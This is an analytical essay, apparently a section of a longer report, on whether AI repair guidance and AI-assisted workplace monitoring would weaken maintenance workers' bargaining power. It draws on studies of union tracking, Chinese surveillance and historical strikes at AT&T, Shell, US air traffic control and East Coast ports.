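To test whether AI guidance makes skilled maintainers replaceable, a company would have to take every regular maintainer off a working facility, or a realistic training plant, and have newcomers maintain it with AI guidance. The regular maintainers could not supervise or answer calls. The guidance system could use its past recordings of their work, since an employer would have those in a real strike. But a team of engineers would also have to plant some faults that appeared in no recording, manual or work order, without telling the newcomers or the people running the AI.

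The researchers would then measure how long the newcomers took to bring output back to normal and keep it there. They would also have to count the spare parts used and the damage done. An experienced crew from a similar plant and a second group of newcomers, with manuals but no AI, should face the same faults. Otherwise nobody could tell whether the guidance had helped or the faults had been easy.

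Tradespeople and office workers should take the test separately, and it would have to run for longer than the facility's buffer.

Finally, the company should repeat the test a year or two after the old crew leaves. By then the machines would have changed, the recordings would be out of date, and no expert would have been there to correct the AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise a similar worry about customer support, where the best agents increasingly followed the AI's suggestions and so gave it fewer original solutions to learn from. Newcomers who did well in the first month might do much worse in the second year, or they might by then have become skilled enough to have bargaining power of their own.

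## Does monitoring catch organising and sabotage early?

An employer with a supply of newcomers guided by AI still has to get them to the machines before the buffer runs out. A month's warning of a walkout would let managers recruit and vet substitutes, or move the organisers to other sites to prevent the walkout. Without warning, they would have to start recruiting on the day the crew stopped work. Early warning matters even more for sabotage, because a broken pump still has to be repaired even if managers find out who broke it.

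Most of the evidence comes from shops, a warehouse, restaurants and Chinese cities. Nobody seems to have measured how much warning monitoring gives employers before a stoppage by maintenance workers.

### Three targets

Open organising includes union drives, petitions and strike votes. Workers want their colleagues to know about these, so managers usually find out without special technology. Monitoring data could show managers where discontent is growing before anyone has called a meeting.

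Secret coordination is a private agreement to act together, for example to refuse an order on a certain day. To detect it, a manager or a police force needs to know who is contacting whom, and preferably what they say.

A worker may deliberately damage a machine without telling anyone. Messages may then contain no sign of it, so an investigator has to rely on records of who was near the machine and how it behaved.

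Many employers already keep work emails and chat messages, door and login records, camera footage and the location of phones or badges. Machines produce readings of temperature, pressure and vibration. A guidance headset would add what a worker sees and says during a repair. A state can add travel bookings, street camera footage and what people post online.

AI can read all these records cheaply as they arrive. Older software could search messages for the word "union", but a language model can also detect when three people on one crew have made the same complaint in different words. It can compare records from different departments, such as repair logs and door records.

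*Surveillance, Spacing, Screaming and Scabbing* (Reiber, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how employers use digital technology against unions. Employers can identify union supporters and push them out, or use large data sets to predict where a union will form. They can also keep workers further apart, or make them afraid to talk online, which leaves less organising to detect. An AI that assigned repair jobs could easily keep two friends at opposite ends of a plant.

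### Union drives at Whole Foods and Amazon

In April 2020 Business Insider reported that Whole Foods, an American grocery chain owned by Amazon, was scoring each of its 510 stores by the risk that staff would unionise. Its reporter had seen documents and spoken to at least five people who knew about the scores, according to Computer Weekly's *Amazon's Whole Foods uses heat mapping to track unionisation efforts*. The company combined more than two dozen measures and displayed the results on a map. The measures included staff turnover, racial diversity, "loyalty", calls to a personnel tip line, safety violations, distance from a union office, and local unemployment and poverty (Common Dreams, 2020). In a statement quoted in Inverse's *Whole Foods is tracking which stores are most likely to unionize*, the company said "early identification" let it direct resources to the stores at risk.

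Most of these measures describe a store or its neighbourhood. Managers could use them to decide where to look for organising, but not which workers to suspect.

There seems to be no public record of how often the scores were right. In January 2025 a store in Philadelphia became the first in the chain to unionise (Hadero and Baumann, 2025, *Whole Foods Market in Philadelphia becomes the first to unionize*). If the company had flagged the riskiest tenth of its stores in 2020, at least 50 of the 51 flagged stores would still have had no union nearly five years later. An outsider could not tell whether those were false alarms or cases in which the company stepped in and stopped a union from forming.

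*Weaponizing the Workplace* (2025), by Northwestern University researcher Teke Wiggin, examines Amazon's campaign against a union drive that was already widely known at its warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama. Wiggin interviewed dozens of workers and obtained records from the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces American union law. In 2021 the workers rejected the union by 1,798 votes to 738, with 5,867 eligible to vote. The American Prospect (2025) concluded that this result proved Amazon's system of surveillance and discipline was "highly effective".

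The vote is weaker evidence than that, because there was no similar warehouse where Amazon fought a union without the system. Some workers may have voted against the union because they were content with their pay or believed the company's arguments. Northwestern University (2025) notes that an Amazon spokesperson responded to Wiggin's claims in The Register. The case is also mainly about pressure on workers once a campaign is public, so an employer can learn little from it about detecting a campaign early.

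### What the law allows

American law has protected most private-sector workers' right to organise since 1935, and the labour board treats spying on union activity as illegal interference. But an employer can usually record workers for safety or productivity, and may learn about organising from the same recordings. In 2022 the board's general counsel proposed that the board presume intrusive monitoring is illegal if it would discourage a reasonable employee from organising. A successor withdrew the proposal in February 2025.

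The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, wants the board to adopt a similar rule. EPIC's *Who's Got the Power?* (2026) uses the term "algorithmic unionbusting" for using workplace technology to identify, coerce or remove organisers, though EPIC concedes that the practice can be hard to identify. EPIC also wants employers to be required to disclose all workplace surveillance, and Congress to pass the Stop Spying Bosses Act. State governments could also act, but in October 2025 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers.

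European Union law is stricter. It treats trade union membership as sensitive data, which employers can process only in limited circumstances. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act also classes AI that monitors and evaluates workers as high-risk, which brings duties such as human oversight. In late 2025, however, the European Commission proposed postponing those duties until as late as December 2027.

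The EU rule closest to banning a map like Whole Foods' covers only platform companies, such as delivery apps. Under a directive that member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, these companies may not process workers' private conversations or use personal data to predict whether they will organise. The directive might well cover a firm that hired people through an app to carry out an AI's instructions, but probably not a chip plant that gave headsets to its own staff.

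Laws like these seem to make a difference when someone enforces them. *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* finds that technology from the Chinese company Huawei helps autocracies carry out digital repression but has no detectable effect in democracies, which are more likely to have privacy laws, institutions that punish governments for breaking them, and active civil societies. An AI-enforced regime could buy the same equipment as a democracy and use it without these limits.

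### Political organising in China

The best evidence about monitoring without such limits comes from China. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, compared about 3,000 counties and city districts as the police introduced a surveillance system called the Golden Shield. The first phase linked population databases, identity checks and internet monitoring. If a person on a watch list booked a ticket to Beijing to petition the government, the system notified the local police, who sent officers to stop the journey. The second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties and districts, in three waves between 2008 and 2012.

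Once the cameras were working, police in the pilot counties arrested about 0.1 more political activists per county each year than police in the other counties. This is a large increase, since the average county had only 0.13 such arrests a year. The police apparently used the new information to do more rather than to save money, because counties that had completed the first phase spent between 3.6 and 11.6 per cent more on police, prosecutors and courts, even though central government paid for most of the surveillance system.

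About 82 per cent of the detentions were for political offences such as association, speech and spreading information, which often come before a protest. But the data do not distinguish people who would have organised something from harmless people whom the police had misjudged. By 2017 the gap in arrests between pilot counties and the rest had closed. Xu suggests that the police might already have arrested most dissidents, or that people might have learned to hide, but could not test either explanation.

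Spending on welfare grew more slowly in counties with the system. Xu argues that rulers have to keep everyone reasonably happy when they can't tell committed opponents from mildly discontented people, but find it cheaper to arrest the committed few once they can identify them. Maintainers might face the same change. A ruler who feared a stoppage might raise the whole crew's pay, but one who also knew who would lead it would have to deal with only two or three people.

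In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether facial recognition reduces unrest. They matched almost three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with news reports of protests, public demands and threats. Local police bought more facial recognition in the three months after unrest but only slightly more just before it, so they were mostly reacting to unrest they had not anticipated.

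Police buy facial recognition where they expect trouble, so simply comparing places with and without it would be misleading. Beraja and colleagues therefore used local weather, which can make a protest more or less likely when protests are happening elsewhere in China. They found that the weather's effect was about a quarter smaller in places whose police had one standard deviation more facial recognition, and about half as large where the police had also bought more cameras. The first estimate is only marginally significant in some versions of the analysis. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, did not reduce the weather's effect, which makes it more likely that policing was the cause.

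Facial recognition is most useful against people who gather in public, so these results are better evidence about open protest than about a private agreement among four technicians. They also predate AI that can read everyone's messages, and a regime with current AI could probably detect more. But even with the cameras, about half the effect of protest-friendly weather remained.

The police also hired fewer people in the year after they bought the technology, and more of their new recruits worked at desks. An AI-enforced regime would presumably take this much further. Its control might still weaken over time. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, find that surveillance in China makes people follow everyday rules more closely, but the effect fades as they get used to it.

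### Theft in restaurants

Studies of theft at work are probably the nearest thing to evidence on sabotage, because a thief also acts secretly against the employer and often alone. In *Cleaning House*, Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2013) studied 392 American restaurants whose owners installed software to flag possible theft by waiters, such as taking a customer's cash and then cancelling the sale. The software sent managers a weekly report of suspicious transactions. The supplier installed it in different restaurants at different times, for reasons unrelated to how much theft there was, so the researchers could compare restaurants that already had the software with those still waiting.

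Identifiable theft fell by 22 per cent, or $24 a week per restaurant. Total revenue rose by $2,975 a week, about 7 per cent. Pierce and colleagues suggest that waiters worked harder for tips to make up for lost theft income, or that the software stopped far more theft than it could identify. The published version, *Cleaning House* (2015), attributes most of the improvement to changes in workers' behaviour rather than staff turnover. Dismissals seem to have been rare. Waiters who had stolen were more likely to leave, but they seldom left in the two weeks after being named in a report.

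Monitoring that workers know about can therefore prevent misconduct without catching many people. It might also deter a technician who had thought about damaging a machine. But the waiters stole for money and could earn some of it back honestly. Someone who wanted to stop a regime from using its computers would have no such alternative and might accept a high risk of being caught.

The software's designers also avoided most false alarms by reporting only cases too blatant for a waiter to explain. They could accept missing a lot of theft because each incident cost little, and a waiter who stole every week would probably be caught eventually. An employer that feared losing a whole cooling system would want to act on much weaker evidence.

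### A hundred false alarms

Suppose a company has 10,000 maintainers and 20 of them are planning to damage equipment. Its monitoring system catches 90 per cent of the plotters and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of everyone else. It therefore flags 18 plotters, but also about 100 of the 9,980 innocent workers. These false positives make up about 85 per cent of the roughly 118 people flagged.

Most of the names are wrong because plotters are so rare. If the company used an equally accurate system to find union supporters, and 2,000 of its workers supported a union, the system would flag 1,800 supporters and only 80 other people, so about 96 per cent of the names would be right. Monitoring is much better at finding common things, such as support for a union, than rare ones, such as a plot to break a machine.

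Real error rates for sabotage would be hard to measure. A company that had suffered three acts of sabotage in its history would have too few examples to train a system or to test whether it caught 90 per cent of cases or 30 per cent. The number of innocent people flagged would also depend on how often the system ran. If it checked everyone once a month and its mistakes were random, it would flag more than 1,100 innocent people at least once within a year. In practice it would probably keep flagging many of the same people, such as those who worked odd hours, so fewer people would be affected but they would face repeated trouble.

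An employer could reduce false alarms by investigating before acting. If a second check cleared 95 per cent of the innocent people on the list and 10 per cent of the plotters, about 16 plotters and five innocent people would remain. AI could make such checks cheap, but the second check helps this much only if it uses different evidence. If the first system flagged a technician because she entered a plant room at night, checking the same door records again would not clear her.

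### Why suspicion is cheaper when workers are replaceable

Whether an employer can tolerate false alarms depends on how much harm it suffers from losing an innocent worker. AI guidance reduces that harm, which connects guidance to monitoring in the argument that maintainers will lose their leverage early.

Suppose each plotter would do $500,000 of damage, and the company dismisses all 118 people on its original list. The table uses invented replacement costs to compare skilled maintainers with workers who depend on AI guidance.

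| | Skilled maintainers | AI-guided workers |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of replacing one worker | $200,000 | $5,000 |
| Cost of dismissing all 118 | $23.6 million | $590,000 |
| Damage prevented | $9 million | $9 million |

The company would lose so much by dismissing a skilled maintainer that it would need to be at least 40 per cent sure the person was a plotter before dismissal was worthwhile. It would need to be only 1 per cent sure to dismiss an AI-guided worker.

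The same monitoring system becomes much more threatening when workers are easy to replace, even if it gets no more accurate. An employer would think hard before dismissing a skilled technician seen talking to a union organiser, but might dismiss an AI-guided newcomer even if the conversation had nothing to do with the union. If guided newcomers turned out to be poor at handling unfamiliar faults, dismissing a skilled technician over a false alarm would remain costly, and managers would have to keep many workers they suspected.

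The calculation leaves out lawsuits, lost morale and the harm to the people dismissed. In a democracy, employment law and unions can make an employer pay for some of this. A dictator can ignore most of it, but he can't ignore the loss of people who keep the machines running.

The Soviet secret police worked inside factories from the 1920s, according to *Counter-Intelligence in a Command Economy* (Harrison and Zaksauskienė, 2014). Under Stalin, repeated purges destroyed millions of lives, and information reaching the leadership became unreliable because people were afraid or used denunciations to settle private grievances. Later, the KGB had agents in power plants and shipyards as well as offices, according to the Hoover Institution. It kept people it distrusted out of skilled and supervisory jobs, and Harrison and Zaksauskienė suggest that the economy may have lost talent as a result. A regime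 whose AI supplied the talent could exclude people on the same grounds with much less harm to its economy.

A regime can also respond to suspicion with something milder than dismissal. *If You Do Not Change Your Behaviour* (Harrison, 2015) describes the KGB's "zero-tolerance" policing in Lithuania from the 1950s to the 1980s, in which officers often warned people about minor disloyalty instead of arresting them. A warned technician can go back to work the next day, so a false alarm does the regime less harm, even when the technician is skilled. Scarce skills therefore protect workers less against intimidation than against dismissal.

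Substitutes are also a security risk, however. An employer that replaces 118 maintainers gives access to its most important machines to people it knows less about than the workers it dismissed. Vetting them thoroughly would use up some of the time that AI guidance had saved. A ruler worried about sabotage might reasonably prefer to keep the existing crew, even if they were resentful, because the police had watched them for ten years.

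### What monitoring may not prevent

Machines often break down without sabotage, and the readings from a worn part may look much like those from a part that someone has damaged. This ambiguity protects innocent workers in a democracy, where an employer that accuses one of a crime needs evidence that will stand up in court, but not in a dictatorship whose police don't need proof. Stalin's police looked for disloyalty behind failures to meet the economic plan, removed the people they judged disloyal, and left other agencies to deal with the plan. But a ruler who treated every breakdown as sabotage would lose good technicians without getting the machines repaired. The ambiguity therefore remains a problem for a dictator unless the technicians are easy to replace.

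Where strikes are legal, monitoring adds little early warning because employers usually know that a strike is coming. Unions at companies such as Samsung bargain in public, and in many countries a union has to hold a vote or give notice before a strike. Monitoring might still help an employer guess how many people will walk out. It matters much more where strikes are illegal, because workers there have to prepare in secret or act without preparation.

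Surveillance may also make people angry enough to resist. *Does State Repression Spark Protests?* (Hager and Krakowski, 2022) examines secret police officers in Upper Silesia, a region of communist Poland with 297 municipalities. Communities with more officers had more protests by the trade union Solidarity but less of what Hager and Krakowski call sabotage. In 62 dissidents' accounts, anger was the emotion most closely associated with surveillance. Some people also protested in public to prove they were not informers.

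To separate cause from effect, the study compared places where the secret police had recruited the local priest with places where they had not. In a correction, Hager and Krakowski (2024) reported that the fall in sabotage was still statistically significant in this test, but the increase in protests no longer was. They note that the corrected test used few communities and that other parts of the study still link surveillance to protest. They measured sabotage as refusal to do "voluntary" Saturday work, which is closer to an overtime ban than to breaking a machine. The firmest finding is therefore that surveillance reduced quiet refusal, which is one of the main ways maintainers could put pressure on a ruler.

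Digital surveillance may provoke less anger than surveillance by people. Xu (2020), in *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance*, ran an experiment with more than 500 Chinese students and found that both kinds discouraged civic participation, but that digital surveillance did less damage to trust between people and to the government's legitimacy. *Public Response to Escalating Digital Control in China* (2025) reports two survey experiments with more than 2,000 people, in which support for surveillance fell when participants were made aware that the state meant to monitor everyone and repress particular people. However, expressing disapproval in a survey is much easier than walking out of a chip plant.

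Surveillance might help people act together. *State surveillance and collective dissent*, by Nandong, uses a mathematical model to show that surveillance can create a climate of fear, because citizens expect a better-informed government to repress more. But if citizens also have access to public information, surveillance can give them an opportunity to coordinate. A dictator can reduce that opportunity by controlling the news, so resentment probably survives under a dictatorship more often than the ability to act on it.

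Finally, a mass refusal may need very little planning, so even a dictator with excellent monitoring could fail to see it coming. If a technician died because managers had ignored a gas leak, a whole shift might walk out within the hour, and no earlier message or meeting would have revealed it.

However, the dictator would know within minutes exactly who had taken part. Workers who expected this might hesitate to be the first to put down their tools, which could stop an unplanned refusal.

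## What happened in earlier partly automated workplaces

When a maintenance crew manages to strike, the outcome depends on how long the machines keep running without the crew and who else can maintain them. The evidence for this has to come from past strikes, since trials of AI advice and studies of surveillance cannot show it. Some of those strikes took place in industries where machines had taken over much of the work but still needed people to maintain them.

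### Telephones that kept working

Telephone operators once connected every call by hand. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) describes how AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, replaced them with automatic switches that callers controlled by dialling. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and converted its last manual exchange in 1978. The change took so long partly because small exchanges gained little from the equipment, and partly because the operators' work affected almost everything else the company did, including pricing and billing.

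Dial and manual service therefore existed side by side for decades, and strikes disrupted manual service much more. In April 1947 about 340,000 telephone workers walked out across the United States. On the first day, the strike stopped 80 per cent of long-distance calls but less than a quarter of local service, according to a newspaper photograph's caption on Calisphere (1947). *U.S. Phone Strikes Settled After Three Weeks’ Stoppage* (Grey River Argus, 1947) reported that after more than three weeks long-distance service was still only 40 per cent of normal, but automatic telephones had worked almost perfectly throughout.

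The automatic exchanges still needed maintenance. At the start of the strike, Chronicle (Levin)'s *Telephone Strike in Full Swing* (1947) predicted that dial service would continue unless equipment broke down, and little of it seems to have broken down in the weeks that followed. But in North Dakota and Minnesota, a snowstorm had brought down telephone lines, and maintenance workers refused to repair them. The Associated Press had to send its news to Bismarck by way of Montana (Prairie Public, 2022). The storm damage gave the maintenance workers there real leverage.

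AT&T made no wage offer for three weeks, then made one on condition that local unions did not clear it with the national federation that had called the strike. Unions had signed 17 contracts within five weeks, and the strike collapsed, according to the history published by the federation's successor, the Communications Workers of America (CWA). Weak organisation probably contributed as much to the failure as dial telephones did, since 34 of the federation's 51 member unions had broken away a year earlier to sign their own agreements.

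The next national strike was a better test because the network was far more automated and the union was stronger. On 18 April 1968, some 200,000 operators, engineers and line workers walked out, and managers and office staff took over the switchboards, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Phone Strike Still On*. In Arizona, non-union staff were doing about two-thirds of the strikers' jobs by the next day, and supervisors were doing the rest. Service there was near normal, the Arizona Daily Star reported. Time's *Telephones* reported only minor breakdowns nationally, but a company spokesman quoted by This Is Tucson expected that repairs and new installations might slow down.

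After 18 days, the strikers nevertheless won a rise in pay and benefits of nearly 20 per cent over three years. AT&T may have preferred to settle because its managers could not keep doing the strikers' jobs on top of their own. As a regulated monopoly, it could also hope to recover the cost of higher wages by charging customers more. High inflation reduced the real value of the gain, and the union struck again in 1971 to make up for it. That strike lasted a week and won an even larger package.

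In 1971 and 1972, 38,000 New York Telephone employees defied their national union and struck for more than seven months. They lost, as one of them recalls in Dissent's *Work & Technology in Telephone*. By then the union had noticed that automation could make strikes less effective. Its files, listed in NYU Libraries' *Series VII*, include a handbook from those years by a committee on how to strike effectively in an automated industry.

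Moody (1998), in *Worker Resistance in Telecommunications*, argues that strikes had never been able to shut down the automated network. They delayed repairs, new installations and operator services, which hardly hurt a monopoly because customers couldn't switch to another company. By 1998, business customers wanted new digital lines installed and repaired at once, and rival companies were ready to take their orders. Strikers at Bell Atlantic settled after two days that year and those at US West after two weeks, with new limits on forced overtime and subcontracting.

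Moody wrote for a socialist magazine and may give the strikes too much credit, since the companies also went on cutting jobs. But his explanation is useful because it doesn't depend on the technicians' skill. The same delayed repair cost the company more once its customers could leave. A ruler who controlled the only important computers in a country would be more like the old monopoly and could make most users wait.

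### Supervisors in the refinery

Refineries seemed much harder to run without their usual workers. Shutting one down and restarting it is slow and can be dangerous, and a stoppage at a large refinery holds up crude oil from many fields. *Cat Crackers and Picket Lines* (Priest, 2018) shows how much bargaining power this once gave American refinery unions. In 1952 a month-long strike shut down a third of the country's refining capacity and won a 15 per cent pay rise.

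During the 1950s, companies installed remote and automatic controls and better sensors, so workers had fewer valves and gauges to check by hand. Managers then began to cut jobs. They hired outside contractors for large maintenance jobs, asked operators to do small repairs, and created a "universal mechanic" to do work that had belonged to several trades. When unions struck against these changes, companies tried running the plants themselves. Standard Oil of Indiana restarted several units in 1959 with engineers, clerks and supervisors, and its workers came back after 191 days. Gulf Oil used 600 supervisors and technical staff to run part of a Texas refinery in the winter of 1961–62, and won in six weeks.

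Shell set out to do the same at full production. On 19 August 1962 about 5,200 workers struck at its refineries and chemical plants in Texas, Louisiana and Illinois. Half of the employees in Shell's plants did some kind of maintenance, so the company lost its repairers as well as its operators. Supervisors, engineers, researchers, accountants and secretaries took their places after intensive safety training, working 12-hour shifts seven days a week. Priest writes that within three months the refineries were running close to capacity with half the usual number of people.

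Shell's newsletters to staff at its Houston refinery show supervisors learning the work. In the first week, a foreman could not get his welding machine to work because he had forgotten to attach his cable and the ground wire was disconnected (Shell, 1962). Supervisors also stopped writing safety permits for most jobs, since they would have been issuing them to themselves. Six weeks later, the refinery's catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into petrol, took in more than 60,000 barrels in a day, a record according to Shell (1962). By 19 November, every unit was running and the refinery was processing 140,000 barrels a day (Shell, 1962).

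These newsletters were meant to keep up morale, and union officials suspected that Shell exaggerated its output. But the company was still making such claims in June 1963, when it announced that the refinery had processed 40 million barrels since the strike began ten months earlier (Shell 1963), which is about 130,000 a day.

The substitutes maintained the machines as well as running them. They repaired leaks in a furnace in the first week and later overhauled whole units. Shell reported that in May 1963 they were cleaning a distillation column with acid and had stopped a pump and a compressor for repairs. Nobody seems to have published a count of the jobs they put off, so how far maintenance fell behind is unknown.

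The Illinois unions settled first. The Louisiana workers returned in February 1963 with a 5 per cent pay rise, which Shell described as the industry pattern. The Houston workers stayed out until August, 11 months and 20 days after they had stopped work. Shell then cut about 890 jobs across the three sites through severance pay and early retirement, and won the right to have operators do routine maintenance. The union got limits on how much of this maintenance operators would have to do.

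Priest calls the strike a watershed, after which the union could no longer credibly threaten to shut down a refinery. Automation was only part of the reason. A 1947 law had let companies classify more employees as supervisors, who could not belong to the union's bargaining unit, so Shell had a large reserve of trained staff on its payroll before the strike began. The 1945 and 1952 strikes had also come when the government badly needed fuel, whereas in 1962 oil companies had weak profits and thought they had too many workers.

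The Shell strike is hard to reconcile with the argument that unwritten skill protects workers' bargaining power. Robert Linhart, a French sociologist who interviewed petrochemical workers in the 1970s, found that they ran their plants by recipes developed through trial and error, which often differed from the engineers' instructions. In his essay, translated by Viewpoint Magazine, one worker says the plant had too many details for supervisors to know them all. Yet Shell's supervisors managed without the strikers. Some had probably done the work before, and they had months to rediscover the recipes.

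Linhart also describes the work-to-rule, in which workers follow every written procedure exactly. Production suffers because the plant normally depends on them to depart from the procedures. Managers cannot easily defeat this tactic with substitutes, because the workers never leave. If an AI had recorded how the workers really did their jobs, managers could use it to identify the missing departures, but they would then have to order workers to break the company's own safety rules.

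Refinery owners again used supervisors to replace strikers in 1969, when more than 50,000 workers struck, and in 2015, when 6,550 did. By 2015 the union's main complaints included the use of contractors for routine maintenance, which it said made the plants less safe. MarineLink reported that a non-union control engineer at a Toledo refinery resigned weeks before he was due to retire, after warning his managers for months that the strikers' replacements might not be properly trained.

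### Who controls the machine

The struggle over automated work also goes on between strikes. David Noble's *Forces of Production* (1984), a history of American machine tools, compares two ways of automating a lathe or milling machine after the Second World War. In record playback, which General Electric engineers developed in the 1940s, a skilled machinist operated the machine by hand to make the first part while it recorded its movements on tape. The machine could then replay the tape to make copies. In numerical control, which the US Air Force paid engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to develop, a programmer in an office worked out the movements from a drawing.

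Record playback left machinists in charge of programming, because the tape recorded their skilled work. Noble argues that managers and the military preferred numerical control largely because it took programming away from the shop floor. His critics reasonably answer that the Air Force wanted aircraft parts with complicated curves that machinists could hardly cut by hand, so there might have been no good performance to record. Noble's evidence about managers' motives is stronger than his case that record playback could have met all the Air Force's needs.

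Numerically controlled machines still needed machinists too. Programs contained mistakes, tools wore down and castings varied, so somebody had to stand at the machine and step in before it ruined an expensive part. Noble describes operators who used the speed control to run the machine well below its programmed rate. When General Electric's costly new machines performed poorly at one of its Massachusetts plants, the company gave operators there more responsibility for some years. It later ended the experiment, a decision Noble attributes to managers' reluctance to share authority.

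A guidance headset resembles record playback because a skilled worker must do the job once before it can be copied. Under record playback, machinists would have kept some leverage as long as customers kept ordering new kinds of parts, but during a strike the employer could have kept making every part already on tape. Maintainers would be in the same position once an employer had recorded their repairs.

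British coal mines are a closer comparison to monitored maintenance. From the 1970s the state-owned National Coal Board developed MINOS, a computer system that let a few people in a surface control room monitor and operate conveyors, pumps and other underground equipment. Miners still worked at the coal face, and electricians and fitters still went underground to make repairs.

Jonathan Winterton and colleagues, who studied MINOS in the early 1980s, argued that it took skill and control from both groups. Before MINOS, a face team could stop for a while and give its own account of the delay. The system recorded when the coal-cutting machine stopped and for how long, so managers could question that account. It also tracked the condition of machines and checked for signs of failure, which moved some diagnosis from the craftsmen to the computer. The researchers' conclusions broadly fit Braverman's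 view of deskilling, but they were partly predictions, because the Coal Board was still installing much of the system. A computer that detects a failing gearbox can also save a fitter from a dangerous breakdown.

### Replacing the air traffic controllers

On 3 August 1981 about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike for higher pay and a shorter working week. Computers already processed flight plans and labelled aircraft on the radar screens, but controllers still decided how to keep the aircraft apart. Federal law banned the strike, and President Reagan gave the strikers 48 hours to return, then dismissed more than 11,000 of them, about 70 per cent of the workforce.

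The government had no buffer, because an aircraft in the air needs a controller immediately. It also could not train new controllers quickly, because a recruit needed years to qualify fully. But it had prepared a plan to run fewer flights. About 3,000 supervisors, several thousand controllers who had not joined the strike or had returned, and several hundred military controllers kept the system open. At first, the plan roughly halved traffic at the busiest airports. Airlines were soon flying about three-quarters of their normal schedules, although some limits lasted into 1983.

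Officials expected to rebuild the workforce within two years, but it took closer to ten. The remaining controllers worked long weeks, and airlines and passengers put up with delays. The strikers lost their jobs, their union lost its right to represent controllers, and the government did not lift its ban on rehiring them until 1993.

How long it takes to replace workers depends heavily on what level of service the employer will accept. Restoring full staffing took about ten years, which should have made the controllers almost impossible to defeat. But the government needed only a few days to provide an air service that most people could still use. The controllers' skill was scarce and hard to teach, but the government could reduce the amount of work until it had enough people to do it.

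A regime could do the same with its computers. If its remaining technicians could maintain only half of them, it might switch off those that served companies and the public and keep the ones that ran its police. Threatening to stop work would then give the technicians leverage only if the threat covered the police computers.

### Ports that stopped

Heavy mechanisation doesn't always let an employer keep operating during a strike. At a modern port, one crane driver does work that once took gangs of men. Yet when about 45,000 dockworkers struck at ports from Maine to Texas on 1 October 2024, container traffic there stopped. They went back after three days with an agreed pay rise of about 62 per cent over six years. Employers had offered close to 50 per cent before the strike.

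The union and employers left automation for later talks. In January 2025 they agreed on a contract that still ruled out fully automated terminals but let employers introduce new equipment under conditions meant to protect jobs.

Mechanisation had left a small number of dockworkers handling a great deal of trade, so their strike is a good example of bargaining power that comes from workers' position in the supply chain. Port employers also had too few supervisors to drive the cranes and handle the cargo along a whole coast, and other unionised dockworkers were unlikely to help them. But the strike lasted only three days, which is too short to show how the employers would have coped with a long stoppage. President Biden also helped the strikers. Five weeks before a presidential election, he declined to seek a court order that could have sent them back to work for 80 days, and he pressed the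 employers to raise their offer.

### What made the difference

The strikes differed most in who was available to fill in and how much work they could do:

| Dispute | Who filled in | Service during the strike | Result for strikers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephones, 1968 | Managers and non-union staff | Close to normal for 18 days | Nearly 20 per cent more in pay and benefits over three years |
| Shell refineries, 1962–63 | Supervisors, engineers and office staff | Close to capacity within three months | A small pay rise, fewer jobs and weaker work rules |
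| Air traffic control, 1981 | Supervisors, non-strikers and military controllers | About half of flights at the busiest airports, then about three-quarters overall | Dismissal and the loss of their union |
| Ports, 2024 | Nobody on a large scale | Container traffic stopped for three days | About 62 per cent more pay over six years |

Dial exchanges could run for a long time without the strikers, so AT&T needed substitutes mainly for work that machines did not yet do. Refineries could run for much less time, but Shell could find substitutes among its own office staff. The ports had neither advantage. The workers' skill does not predict the results well, since air traffic controllers were probably the hardest to train and lost the most. A strike can also win something without stopping the service, as the telephone workers' strike did.

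All these employers could defer some maintenance, meaning they could postpone inspections, servicing or repairs that were already due. Deferral makes a strike look cheaper than it is, because a machine with a worn seal may run well for months before it fails. If a plant services each of its 100 pumps every 20 weeks, it needs to do five services a week. If substitutes can manage only three, the plant falls behind by two a week. It would have missed about five services after an 18-day strike and about 100, or one for every pump, after a year.

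Deferred maintenance gains strikers little if the pumps fail after they have settled, because their employer can then pay them overtime to catch up. It helps them during a strike only if the dispute is long, or if managers foresee the damage and would rather settle than risk it. A strike that begins during planned maintenance can also add to the employer's costs immediately. Brelsford reported that Tesoro's refinery in Martinez, California, had been under maintenance for about a month when its workers walked out in 2015, and that the strike prolonged the work.

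An employer that permanently dismisses its maintenance crew has nobody left to catch up on missed work. The air traffic system had a similar problem when it had to train thousands of recruits while its few experienced controllers were already overworked. A ruler who replaced every maintainer after a strike might have no trouble for the first few months, then more and more breakdowns in the second year.

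None of these employers had AI guidance, and nearly all their substitutes already worked in the industry. Shell's success is weak evidence that an outsider guided by AI could run a refinery, though its accountants and secretaries did help. If guidance does work for outsiders, it would matter most at places like the ports, where employers had too few insiders to use as substitutes. It would have helped AT&T much less, because AT&T could already keep its service going.

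All the disputes also took place in democracies. Shell's strikers could picket for almost a year and then return to their jobs, and dockworkers could expect a president to worry about voters. A dictator could arrest a crew's leaders or force the others to work. But every employer that kept running could do so because enough supervisors and non-strikers came to work, and a dictator whose own supervisors sided with the crew would not have had that backup staff.

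## Bargaining power in chip plants and data centres

The closest test of these arguments so far is a 2026 pay dispute at Samsung Electronics. The South Korean company makes about a third of the world's DRAM, the working memory in phones, servers and most other computers. Its memory plants are highly automated, and spending on AI had pushed its profits to a record. In May, about 48,000 of its workers were ready to strike for 18 days, but the company and the union settled about 90 minutes before the strike was due to begin.

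The union represented chip staff in general, so we can't tell from the dispute what maintenance workers would have won alone. The dispute is better evidence of how an employer, a court and a government react when the people who keep chip plants running threaten to leave.

### Why the workers threatened to strike

Samsung kept unions out for most of its 88 years. According to Tech Times' *Samsung First-Ever Majority Union Collapses* (2026), the union that led the dispute grew from about 6,300 members in September 2025 to 76,000 in April 2026.

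That September, Samsung's Korean rival SK Hynix agreed to give staff 10 per cent of its operating profit for the next ten years, with no cap on bonuses. Gioino (2026), in *A 45,000-person labor strike at Samsung’s memory chip plants*, puts the average payout there for 2026 at $460,000 or more. Samsung capped bonuses at half of base salary and had paid none in 2024, after its chip business lost money. The union's chairman, Choi Seung-ho, said about 200 employees had left for SK Hynix in four months.

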